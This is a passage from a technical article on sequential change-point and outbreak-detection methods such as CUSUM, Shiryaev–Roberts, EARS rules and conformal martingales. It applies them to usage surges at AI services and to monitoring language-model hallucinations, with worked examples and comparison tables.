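The exceedance score lets staff rank alerts from different series. In the example above, 120 thousand requests score 0.25 on a Tuesday and 1.67 on a Sunday.

The original algorithm raised too many false alarms. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that it used too few reference weeks and reduced the weight of high counts too heavily. Step 4 reduced the weight of any count whose standardised residual (its distance above the fitted value, in standard deviations) exceeded 1, which in normally distributed data includes about one ordinary count in six. The table compares the original with the improved version and with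 the daily version that Simms and colleagues built during the pandemic.

| | Original | Improved | Daily COVID-19 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 35 weeks from five years | All weeks from five years, except the latest 26 | 42 days, from 56 to 15 days ago |
| Regular pattern | Same season only | Ten seasonal levels | Seven weekday levels |
| Trend | Only if it passes three checks | Almost always | Always |
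| Residual above which a count loses weight | 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The improved version also calculates its threshold from the negative binomial distribution. It includes the trend even when the trend isn't statistically significant, because adding it one week and dropping it the next makes the threshold jump.

The daily version is a better starting point for most AI services, because they lack the five years of comparable data that the improved version requires. The improved version's 26-week gap is also a problem, because a service growing tenfold a year more than triples in that time. If the model estimated the growth as eightfold, the expected count would be about 10% too low.

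Simms and colleagues also learned that a change in the denominator can create a false surge. At first they modelled cases relative to the number of tests, to allow for changes in testing. In March 2021 English secondary schools began regular rapid testing, the number of tests jumped, and the share of positive results fell. When testing declined about a week later, the share rose and more areas received a red warning. The team then modelled case numbers alone. An operator that tracks abusive requests as a share of all requests faces the same risk, because a drop in ordinary traffic would look like a rise in abuse.

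### Rules C1 to C3

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed simpler rules for places without long records. *The bioterrorism preparedness and response Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS)* (Hutwagner, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) describes the system that includes them. Interest in such tools grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, when health departments wanted detectors they could set up at once.

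C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C2 does the same but skips the two most recent days, so its reference period runs from nine to three days ago. C3 combines evidence from three days. It takes the C2 scores (the number of standard deviations above the mean) for today and the previous two days, subtracts 1 from each, counts negative results as zero, and raises an alert if the sum is above 2.

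In a hypothetical example, daily requests average 100,000 until day 10, with a standard deviation of exactly 10,000 in every seven-day window. On day 10 they rise to 125,000 and stay there.

| | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 | Alert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (thousands) | 125 | 125 | 125 | |
| C1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| C2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2 |

Only C3 raises an alert, on the second day. The C1 score falls because the surge enters its reference period after one day, raising both the mean and the standard deviation. C2 has the same problem from day 13. All three rules will therefore miss a lasting shift if they don't detect it within the first few days.

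The three-standard-deviation limit is also less strict than it looks. Allévius and Höhle show that with seven reference days, 1.55% of ordinary days exceed it, rather than 0.135%. The false-alarm rate is even higher with very small counts, such as 9.5% when the seven counts are two ones and five twos.

### How the methods compare

Two simulation studies tested the rules and got different results. In *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (2005), Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues added outbreaks to artificial daily counts and recorded the share of outbreaks that each rule detected on at least one day. Noufaily and colleagues (2019) simulated 16 kinds of series modelled on English health data, 100 times each. The table converts both studies' false-alarm rates into days per year. The 2005 rates come from series with no outbreaks.

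| Method | Outbreaks detected (2005) | False-alarm days a year (2005) | False-alarm days a year (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 60% | 10 | 28 |
| C2 | 71% | 10 | 61 |
| C3 | 82% | 18 | 69 |
| RAMMIE | | | 17 |
| Improved Farrington | | | 7 |

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from how they applied the rules. The 2019 study ran C1 to C3 on seven-day totals. Consecutive totals share six of their seven days, so a week of them greatly understates how much the totals normally vary, and the limits come out too low. The 2005 figures are a better guide for an operator that applies the rules to single days, provided the weekday pattern is weak.

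The Farrington algorithm had the fewest false alarms in 2019 and raised alerts on the largest share of outbreak days, but it missed more outbreaks entirely than the other methods, especially small ones. C1 and C2 detected outbreaks fastest. RAMMIE, which works on daily counts, was nearly as fast and typically detected outbreaks two to three days before the slower methods. The study attributes this difference to the smoothing effect of seven-day totals. An operator that needs early warning of a capacity shortage would probably accept RAMMIE's ten extra false alarms a year in exchange for earlier detection.

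Small changes to a simple rule can matter as much as the choice of method. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, modified C2 while holding its alert rate at 1% of days, then tested it on real counts with extra cases added. At military clinics, sensitivity rose from 41% to 82%. The largest gain came from setting a minimum of 1 for the estimated standard deviation, which mainly helps when counts are small. Extending the reference period from 7 to 28 days added nine percentage points. Separating weekdays from weekends added nearly three more at the clinics, which had few weekend visits, but slightly reduced sensitivity at hospital emergency departments, where visits varied little by day of the week.

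*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* found that longer reference periods barely improved predictions in New York City, and kept the seven-day period. This is consistent with Tokars and colleagues, who also found no improvement in predictions. They attributed the higher sensitivity of longer periods to a steadier estimate of the standard deviation, which a test of prediction error can't detect.

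### Short histories

C1 can start after one week, but a short history makes its limit unreliable. The next table applies Allévius and Höhle's formula to reference periods of different lengths. Its last column gives the standard error of an estimated growth rate when ordinary days vary by 10%.

| Reference days | Ordinary days above a limit of three standard deviations | Standard deviations needed to cut this to 0.135% | Standard error of daily growth (percentage points) |
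|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.55% | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 0.62% | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 28 | 0.33% | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| 42 | 0.25% | 3.2 | 0.13 |

Two to four weeks of data are enough to set a usable limit on a steady series, but estimating growth takes longer. After two weeks, the standard error of the estimated daily growth rate is 0.66 percentage points. A service on course to grow tenfold in a year grows only 0.63% a day, so the data can't distinguish it from one that isn't growing. After six weeks, the 95% range for its annual growth is still wide, from about fourfold to 25-fold, but it excludes zero growth, so six weeks is a reasonable minimum for a baseline with a trend.

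A new service can make up for some of its missing history by using data from similar services. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (Kline, Hyder and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with COVID-19 cases in Ohio's counties. The model gives each county its own weekday pattern but assumes that these patterns vary around a statewide average, so the estimated pattern for a county with little data stays close to that average. It also assumes that neighbouring counties have similar trends, which makes the estimates for small counties more stable.

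Suppose a company's older products have an average Sunday factor of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between products. A new product's first two Sundays give an estimate of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.07. Averaging the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, gives 0.78. If the product's own estimate is still 0.85 after ten Sundays, its standard error is about 0.03 and the weighted average rises to 0.82.

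Kline and colleagues' model identified 46% of the counties where cases were rising and correctly cleared 93% of the others. Ohio's existing rule, which required five consecutive days of rising averages, identified 20% and cleared 96%. Some of the improvement came from correcting for late reports rather than from borrowing.

An operator can also reasonably borrow the typical day-to-day variation, expressed as k, from older products. The level and growth rate are harder to borrow because they depend on how popular the new product becomes. The operator can align earlier launches by days since release and check whether the new product falls outside their range, but with only a few launches, that range is a weak guide to what is normal.

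## Detecting a sustained rise by accumulating evidence

A daily alert threshold uses only the current day's count. Suppose a service averages 100 events a day, with a variance of 400, and the average then rises to 120 and stays there. To limit false alarms to about one a year, the operator has to set the threshold near 156, and after the rise only about one day in 27 exceeds it. Two weeks of counts averaging 120 would be much stronger evidence of a rise than any one of those days. If the days are independent, the chance of an average at least that high in two weeks without a rise is about one in 10,000. Sequential change-point methods add up this evidence day by day and raise an alert once the total is large enough.

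### The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one day's count supports a surge. It is the probability of that count if the surge has begun, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. For normally distributed counts with a variance of 400 and means of 120 and 100, the natural logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

ℓ = (x − 110)/20,

where x is the day's count. A count of 130 gives ℓ = 1, which means it is e, or 2.7, times as probable during the surge as before it. A count of 100 gives −0.5. When days are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. They average −0.5 on ordinary days and +0.5 during the surge, in units called nats.

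A plain running total of ℓ would not work, because it falls on ordinary days. After a quiet year it would stand near −180, and a surge would need another year just to bring it back to zero. The statistician Ewan Page removed this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(t)).

The detector raises an alert when W reaches a threshold, b. Xie and colleagues show that the restart has the same effect as trying every possible start date for the surge and keeping the one with the most evidence.

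The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R, instead adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates. It also needs only the previous day's value:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × exp(ℓ(t)).

The table shows both recursions applied to a hypothetical series whose average rises to 120 on day 6. Standard approximations give thresholds of about 4.1 for W and 205 for R, each set to produce one false alarm a year.

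| Day | Events | ℓ | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 118 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 84 | −1.30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 107 | −0.15 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 103 | −0.35 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 131 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 104 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 138 | 1.40 | 2.15 | 31 |
| 9 | 122 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 59 |
| 10 | 117 | 0.35 | 3.10 | 85 |
| 11 | 98 | −0.60 | 2.50 | 47 |
| 12 | 134 | 1.20 | 3.70 | 161 |
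| 13 | 125 | 0.75 | 4.45 | 342 |

Both statistics pass their thresholds on day 13, the eighth day of the surge, although no count came near 156. The low count on day 11 delayed the crossings by only a day or two.

R can also be interpreted as a probability. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) traces the statistic to Albert Shiryaev's 1963 work, which assumed that a change has the same small chance of starting on each day. If surges start once a year on average, the odds that one has already begun are roughly R/365, so an R of 342 means nearly even odds.

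### How long detection takes

A threshold of 365 for R guarantees an average run length of at least 365 days. While nothing has changed, each day's likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so the mean of R rises by 1 a day, and R must take at least 365 days on average to reach 365. The CUSUM keeps only the largest of the terms that R adds up, so exp(W) cannot exceed R when W is above zero. A CUSUM threshold of ln 365, or 5.9, therefore also guarantees an average run length of at least a year.

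Once the surge begins, W rises each day by the average log-likelihood ratio under the new distribution. This average, D, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is the information gained per day. Dividing the threshold by the daily gain gives a rule of thumb:

delay ≈ ln(average run length)/D.

For a normal distribution, D is the squared rise divided by twice the variance. Here D is 400/800, or 0.5 nats a day. With Poisson counts, ℓ = x ln(120/100) − 20, which averages 1.88 nats a day once the mean is 120. The next table compares the resulting delays with those of a single-day threshold that has the same false-alarm rate.

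| Daily variation | Information per day | Delay from the rule | Single-day threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (variance 100) | 1.88 nats | 3 days | 5 days |
| Variance 400 | 0.50 nats | 12 days | 27 days |

Accumulation helps most when the rise is small compared with the daily variation. With Poisson noise the rise is two standard deviations, and the single-day threshold is only a couple of days slower. Reducing false alarms from one a year to one in ten years adds less than five days to the delay in the noisier case, but halving the rise quadruples the delay, because D depends on the square of the rise.

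The rule is only approximate, and here it overestimates the delay. With a threshold of 5.9, the CUSUM does take about 12 days to detect the rise, but its average run length is more than six years. Lowering the threshold to 4.1 shortens the average run length to a year and the average delay to about 8.5 days. An operator should therefore use the rule for planning and set the threshold by simulation or a more accurate approximation.

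The true delay can exceed such estimates because the total usually overshoots the threshold on the last day. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives his 1970 bound of E[(Z⁺)²]/E[Z] on the average overshoot at any threshold, where Z is one day's evidence and Z⁺ is Z with negative values set to zero. In the example the bound is 2.1 nats, so the average delay at a threshold of 4.1 cannot exceed (4.1 + 2.1)/0.5, or about 12 days.

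### In what sense CUSUM is the best detector

In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a detector by its average delay under the least favourable start date and earlier counts, and asked which detector minimises this delay for a given average run length. For CUSUM, the least favourable earlier counts are those that leave W at zero when the surge begins. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the minimum delay as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a slightly modified version, which resets a negative total just before adding the next day's evidence, attains the minimum exactly for every average run length.

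Both proofs assume that data from different days are independent, that the analyst knows the correct distributions before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and lasting. AI use rarely meets all three conditions.

The best detector also depends on the criterion. Moshe Pollak considered Lorden's worst case too pessimistic and averaged the delay over all histories that had not yet caused an alert. Xie and colleagues report that, under his criterion, the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts detector stays within a constant of the minimum as false alarms become rarer. If the aim is to detect a surge on its first day, the single-day threshold is optimal. An operator whose servers would fail within hours of a large jump could reasonably run both a single-day threshold and a CUSUM.

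### When the size of the rise is unknown

The CUSUM in the example assumes a rise to 120. The next table shows the average number of days, rounded, from the start of the surge to the alert when the rise is larger or smaller. Each detector has one false alarm a year.

| Detector | Rise to 110 | Rise to 120 | Rise to 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 110 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| CUSUM designed for 120 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
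| CUSUM designed for 140 | 46 | 11 | 3 |
| Single-day threshold | 88 | 27 | 5 |

Underestimating the size of the rise does little harm, and less than overestimating it, so the sensible choice is the smallest rise that would matter to the operator.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids the guess by searching over both the start date and the size of the rise. For normal counts, the evidence for a surge over the last m days is the square of their total excess over the baseline, divided by 2m times the variance. The GLR statistic is the largest such value over all m. In the series above, the largest value on day 13 comes from the last eight days. Their total excess is 169, so the statistic is 169²/(2 × 8 × 400), or 4.46. The estimated start is day 6, which is correct, and the estimated new level is 121. These estimates help staff look for a cause. The GLR needs a higher threshold, though,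 because searching over many sizes finds more apparent surges in ordinary data.

GLR also needs more computing, because the analyst generally cannot update it from yesterday's value alone. *Sequential change-point detection* describes a window-limited version that searches only the last w days, so its memory and computing needs stop growing. The window must be long enough to detect the smallest rise of interest. A rise to 110 supplies 0.125 nats a day, so by the rule of thumb detecting it takes 47 days. A 14-day window would hold only 1.75 nats of evidence on average, so the detector would usually raise an alarm only after a run of unusually high counts.

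A mixture averages the evidence over several possible sizes instead of choosing the best one. An analyst could run three Shiryaev–Roberts recursions, for rises to 110, 120 and 140, and average their values. The combined value still grows by an average of 1 a day when nothing changes, so a threshold of 365 still guarantees a run length of at least a year. Averaging loses at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of evidence compared with using the correct size alone, which would delay detection of a rise to 120 by about two days.

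### When the distribution is unknown

Any of these methods can fail if the assumed distribution of ordinary counts is wrong. Conformal methods replace the counts with ranks. Each new observation's p-value is its rank among all observations so far, divided by the number of observations, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally probable, the newest one is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the counts. If the analyst ranks from the highest count down, a surge produces too many small p-values.

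A conformal martingale turns these p-values into evidence by a kind of betting. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each observation, multiplies it by a function of the p-value that averages 1 when nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One such function is 0.15p^(−0.85), which multiplies the wealth by 7.5 when p is 0.01 and by 0.27 when p is 0.5.

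*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the standard version can be extremely slow to detect a change, for the same reason as a running total without restarts. With the function above, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 1.05 per ordinary observation. If the mean then rises by 1.2 standard deviations, the logarithm grows by at most about 0.28 per observation. If the rise comes after 1,000 ordinary observations, recovering the lost wealth would take about 3,700 more observations.

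Their remedy is to start a new martingale at every observation. One that starts near the change has no losses to recover. The detector gives each start date a weight and takes the largest weighted value. Because the weights add up to 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas tested both versions with this betting function on normally distributed data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations. They simulated 50 series for each change time and followed each series for up to five times as long after the change as before it. They excluded series with false alarms and assigned the maximum delay to changes that went undetected.

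| Observations before the change | Detected without restarts | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | Not detected within 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The restarts achieved this without causing more false alarms. In 1,000 series of 2,000 observations without a change, the restarted version raised a false alarm in 0.1% of them and the standard version in 0.3%.

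The low detection rate after 250 observations is a limitation for new AI services, which may have less than a year of daily counts. Each count's rank depends on all the earlier counts, including those from the surge itself. When the history is short, surge days soon make up much of it and high counts stop being unusual. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that some version of this problem is unavoidable. A method that works for any distribution and caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm cannot be certain to detect every change that comes after a fixed number of observations. Only the first 250 values distinguish a series that changed after day 250 from one that was always at the new level, and waiting longer adds no more values from before the change.

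Hourly counts would give a longer history, but they have strong daily patterns, so they are not exchangeable. An operator would have to remove those patterns first.

The delays of about 37 observations are also longer than necessary. If both distributions were known, each observation would supply 0.72 nats of evidence, and a detector with the same weights would need about 18 observations after a history of 1,000. A more elaborate version uses earlier ranks to learn which ranks to bet on. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this version attains the shortest possible delay for late changes as the history grows, but their simulations used only the fixed function.

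### E-detectors

Some operators would accept occasional false alarms in exchange for a faster alert. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) provides a framework for them that controls the average run length, or mean time to a false alarm, without assuming a particular distribution. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic. When nothing has changed, its average value at whatever time an analyst chooses to stop is no larger than the average stopping time. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an example, since its mean then grows by 1 a day. Raising an alert when an e-detector reaches 365 guarantees an average run length of at least 365 days.

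E-detectors suit quantities with known limits, such as a share between 0 and 1. Suppose a service normally flags an average of at most 10% of new accounts as automated. An analyst can replace the likelihood ratio in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with 1 + 5(x − 0.10), where x is the day's share. This multiplier averages at most 1 while nothing has changed, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It also holds when days are correlated, provided the expected share given the earlier data is still at most 10%. If the share rises to 14%, the multiplier is about 1.2 a day, and the rule of thumb gives a delay of ln 365/ln 1.2, or 32 days.

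### Detecting when a language model starts making things up

The same methods can monitor what an AI system produces as well as how much people use it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes scoring each completed interaction with a deployed model, for example on correctness or refusals, and running a change-point detector on the scores. An alert could then lead to a human review or the suspension of a feature.

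*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the idea within a single answer. A hallucination is a passage in which a language model states something false or unsupported, and the detector has to flag its start while the model is still writing. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 generated texts in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations; 943 contained at least one. Each token had 33 measured features, including the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Itkin set each detector to average one false alarm per 100 tokens.

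Under a simple normal model, the features provide about 3.5 nats of evidence per token once a hallucination begins. The minimum delay is then (ln 100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower.

| Detector | Delay when it detected the hallucination | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
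| Recurrent neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The last row looks best only if misses are excluded. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so many probably ended before a detector could accumulate enough evidence. CUSUM's optimality results assume a lasting change.

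Most of the improvement over the linear score came from scoring individual tokens better. The non-linear score cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The network's score supplied only 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of what the features seemed to contain, which by itself raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed independent, normally distributed features had a delay of about 41 tokens, longer than the linear score without accumulation. An operator watching for surges in use may likewise gain more from a cleaner measure, such as requests excluding automated traffic, than from a more complex detector.

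### Correlated days

In most records of AI use, one high day tends to follow another even after the analyst removes the weekly pattern. A product launch or a news story can raise traffic for several days, and a detector that treats those days as independent counts one cause as several pieces of evidence. Suppose that the correlation between neighbouring days in the example is 0.5 and halves with each further day of separation. The chance that ten ordinary days average 120 or more is then 2.5%, about thirty times the 0.08% chance for independent days.

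The usual correction for correlated counts is to predict each count from the previous ones and use only the difference from that prediction as evidence. Xie and colleagues describe a generalized CUSUM that does this and remains close to optimal under certain conditions when false alarms are rare. The correction brings false alarms back under control but can't recover the information lost to correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, each day supplies a third as much information as an independent day, so the rule of thumb gives a detection delay of 35 days instead of 12.

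Formulas for correlated data can also overcorrect. In Itkin's study, the scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, for which the standard long-run formula predicts a detection delay of about 126 tokens. The actual delay among the detected cases was 11.5 tokens, because detection came before the long-run behaviour applied. Past data are a safer guide if the analyst handles them correctly. Song warns that shuffling individual observations to set a threshold destroys their correlation. Shuffling whole blocks, such as weeks, preserves most of it, although the result depends on block length.

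### Errors in the baseline

A CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline. If ordinary traffic is 105 a day but the baseline is set at 100, the average run length of the CUSUM in the example falls from 365 days to about 80. At 110 a day, it falls to 27 days. The single-day threshold is less sensitive to this error, with average run lengths of about 174 and 88 days. Before using a CUSUM on a fast-growing service, an operator should therefore check that its forecast errors average close to zero.

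Updating the baseline every day reduces this error, but the surge then enters the baseline, as it does with rules C1 and C2. Suppose the baseline in the example is the mean of the previous 28 days. After a rise to 120, the baseline climbs a little each day, and after two weeks the new counts no longer add evidence. By then the CUSUM has gained 3.75 nats on average, less than its threshold of 4.1, so whether it ever raises an alert depends on chance. With a two-week gap between the reference period and today, the CUSUM would gain 7 nats before the surge entered the baseline.

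Xie points out that a permanently fixed baseline may also be inadequate for AI agents that learn or drift while in use. Their normal behaviour changes, so a detector with an old baseline would keep raising alerts.

### Gradual surges

A gradual surge supplies little evidence at first. Suppose the daily count in the example grows by 1% a day from a baseline of 100. Even a detector designed for exactly this growth gains only 0.5 nats of evidence in the first ten days, compared with 5 nats after a sudden rise to 120. It gains another 3.6 nats in the next ten days and reaches a total of 5.9 on day 23, when the count is about 26% above the baseline.

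The ordinary CUSUM, designed for a sudden rise to 120 events a day, does almost as well. Without random variation, it would reach the same threshold on day 24. It accumulates no evidence until the excess passes 10 events a day, but it soon catches up as the surge grows. Matching the detector to the exact shape of the surge therefore helps little here, and most of the delay comes from the slow growth itself. If the growth were half a percent a day, a detector designed for that rate would need about 37 days. Halving the growth rate lengthens the delay by about 60%, whereas halving the size of a sudden rise quadruples it.

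## Limiting false alarms across many series

An operator may track requests, tokens and new accounts separately for each model, region and type of customer. Each extra series is another source of false alarms, so a limit on false alarms that suits one detector can be much too loose when applied to each of a few hundred. The operator also has to decide whether to set the limit on the average time until a false alarm or on the chance of one within a given period.

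### Four ways to state the limit

Suppose a detector has an average run length of 365 days and the same small chance of a false alarm every day. The table describes this detector in four ways and shows the average run length needed to reduce each probability to 5%.

| Limit on | Promise to the person on call | This detector | Run length needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run length | False alarms will be a year apart on average | 365 days | |
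| Probability within a fixed period | There will probably be none this year | 63% chance of one | 7,100 days |
| Probability over the whole stream | There will probably never be one | 100% chance of one | Infinite |
| Probability within a moving window | There will probably be none in your 30 days on call, whenever they start | 8% chance of one | 585 days |

The average run length is the easiest measure to calculate, but it can hide uneven performance. A detector that raises a false alarm on its first day half the time, and otherwise runs for 729 days before raising one, averages 365 days. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) therefore questions whether the average fully measures risk unless waiting times roughly follow a geometric distribution, as they do when the chance of a false alarm is the same every day.

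A limit on false alarms over a fixed period suits a product launch or a trial with a planned end, but it does not apply after the period ends.

A limit on false alarms over the whole stream is the strongest guarantee, but it makes late surges hard to detect. One way to meet it, as with the restarted conformal martingales, is to weight the possible start dates. Song notes that surges with late start dates then take more evidence to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example in which the weight for day j is 1/(j(j+1)). With these weights, detecting a surge that starts on day 365 takes up to 11.8 extra nats of evidence, or up to 24 more days at the half a nat per day of the earlier CUSUM example.

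Limiting false alarms within a moving window fits a staff rota best. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), T. L. Lai proposed a version in 1998 that limits the probability of the first false alarm falling in any window of a given length. That probability shrinks for later windows because the detector has probably raised its first false alarm already. A later version, by Tartakovsky, limits the probability of a false alarm in a window given that none has occurred before it, which is the situation of someone starting a shift.

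### Two hundred series

Suppose an operator monitors 200 series, and each detector has an average run length of one year. Together the detectors raise about 200 false alarms a year, or four a week. To cut this to one a month, each series needs an average run length of 200 × 365/12, or about 6,100 days. Under the logarithmic rule, this increases the detection delay by about half.

| False alarms from all 200 series | Average run length per series | Delay at 0.5 nats a day |
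|---|---|---|
| 200 a year | 365 days | 12 days |
| 12 a year | 6,083 days | 17 days |
| 1 a year | 73,000 days | 22 days |

The last row applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. These averages hold even if the series are correlated, but false alarms in correlated series tend to occur together. Two hundred false alarms a year might then fall on just twenty days, with ten on each.

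Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the effect of the correction on 100 simulated series, each with 400 observations. In runs where nothing changed, the correction reduced the share with at least one false alarm from 97% to 3%. In other runs, the mean of ten series rose by half a standard deviation. The detectors needed an average of 61 observations to flag 80% of those ten series at once without the correction, and 104 with it. The difference of 43 is close to the 37 that the logarithmic rule predicts for a threshold 100 times as high.

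### The share of alerts that are real

False alarms can outnumber real alerts even at a rate of one a month across all series. If the 200 series have a total of two real surges a year and the detectors catch 90% of them, the operator gets an average of 1.8 real alerts and 12 false ones a year, so only 13% of alerts are real. Detecting every surge would raise that share to only 14%. Cutting false alarms to one a year would raise it to 64%, provided the slower detectors still caught 90% of the surges.

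*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) examined records from England's health surveillance service from August 2013 to October 2015. Each day, software checked more than 12,000 series and raised about 100 alarms. Staff judged one alarm in a thousand to be of public health importance and another six in a thousand worth monitoring. Many of the rest may have been real increases that needed no response. Lake and colleagues also trained a classifier on the staff's decisions, but it correctly classified only 51.5% of the important alarms, so it could not have replaced the epidemiologists.

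English hospital mortality alerts used a far stricter limit. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes monitoring of 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at 135 hospital trusts, with a 0.1% chance each year of a false alarm for each group at each trust. That is an average run length of 1,000 years for a single series, but across all 16,470 series it still allows up to 17 false alarms a year. Over three years, as many as 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) could have been due to chance.

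Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore alerts, a problem called alarm fatigue. Direct evidence of this is harder to find than evidence that operators change their rules to get fewer alarms. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in Cincinnati that scanned emergency calls every hour for clusters of suspicious symptoms. It raised 85 alarms in two and a half years, most of them before May 2009, when the operators added a rule to reduce the number by ignoring clusters of 16 calls or fewer. The average alarm over the whole period involved nine calls, so the rule would have blocked many of them, but it also delays any warning of real contamination until the seventeenth call.

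### A test of drift detectors

Operators of machine-learning systems often monitor many features of the incoming data for drift, a change in a feature's distribution. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five common drift detectors on a public dataset with 14 features, covering the incomes and personal characteristics of about 30,000 people.

Each simulation ran for 30 days and compared one random batch a day with a fixed reference sample. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 records and repeated every setting with five random seeds. To test detection, he gradually raised the ages in the data by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years over ten days.

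The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of records in ten bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones. The detection figures below are for batches of 200.

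| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Drift days flagged, 5-year shift | Drift days flagged, 20-year shift | Days to first detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |

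The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and on 29 of 30 days with batches of 100. Its usual threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. An operator that splits its traffic into many small series could have the same problem.

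The KS test had the best balance of false alarms and detection. Small differences in the false-alarm columns mean little, since a value of 0.2 is one day out of the 150 in five runs. MMD's low false-alarm rate is not an advantage, because it never detected the drift with its default settings.

Singh's published figures don't support the conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and weakened detection somewhat. The false-alarm counts for KS, LSDD and MMD are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and the results include no detection rates for the corrected versions. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

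The uncorrected KS results also look too good. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, while Singh reports fewer than one. This may be because the software corrected for the number of features in both versions. Singh gives alarm fatigue as a reason for limiting false alarms, but the study did not measure it.

### Setting a limit for a moving window

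Another study from July 2026 sets a detector's threshold directly from a limit on false alarms in a moving window. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, designed the method for health data from smartphones. Each day, their detector tests whether behaviour changed on any of the previous seven days and keeps the smallest p-value. For a 10% limit over 14 days, the procedure is:

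1. Simulate 1,000 data sets with no change, each with 30 days of history and 14 days of monitoring.
2. Run the detector on each data set and record its lowest p-value during the 14 days.
3. Set the threshold so that 10% of these lowest values fall at or below it.

Step 2 accounts for the overlap between tests. Neighbouring days use mostly the same data, so 14 daily tests are less likely to produce at least one false alarm than 14 independent tests. The Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this overlap, so its threshold is stricter than necessary. The next table gives results for one feature whose mean rises on the first day of monitoring.

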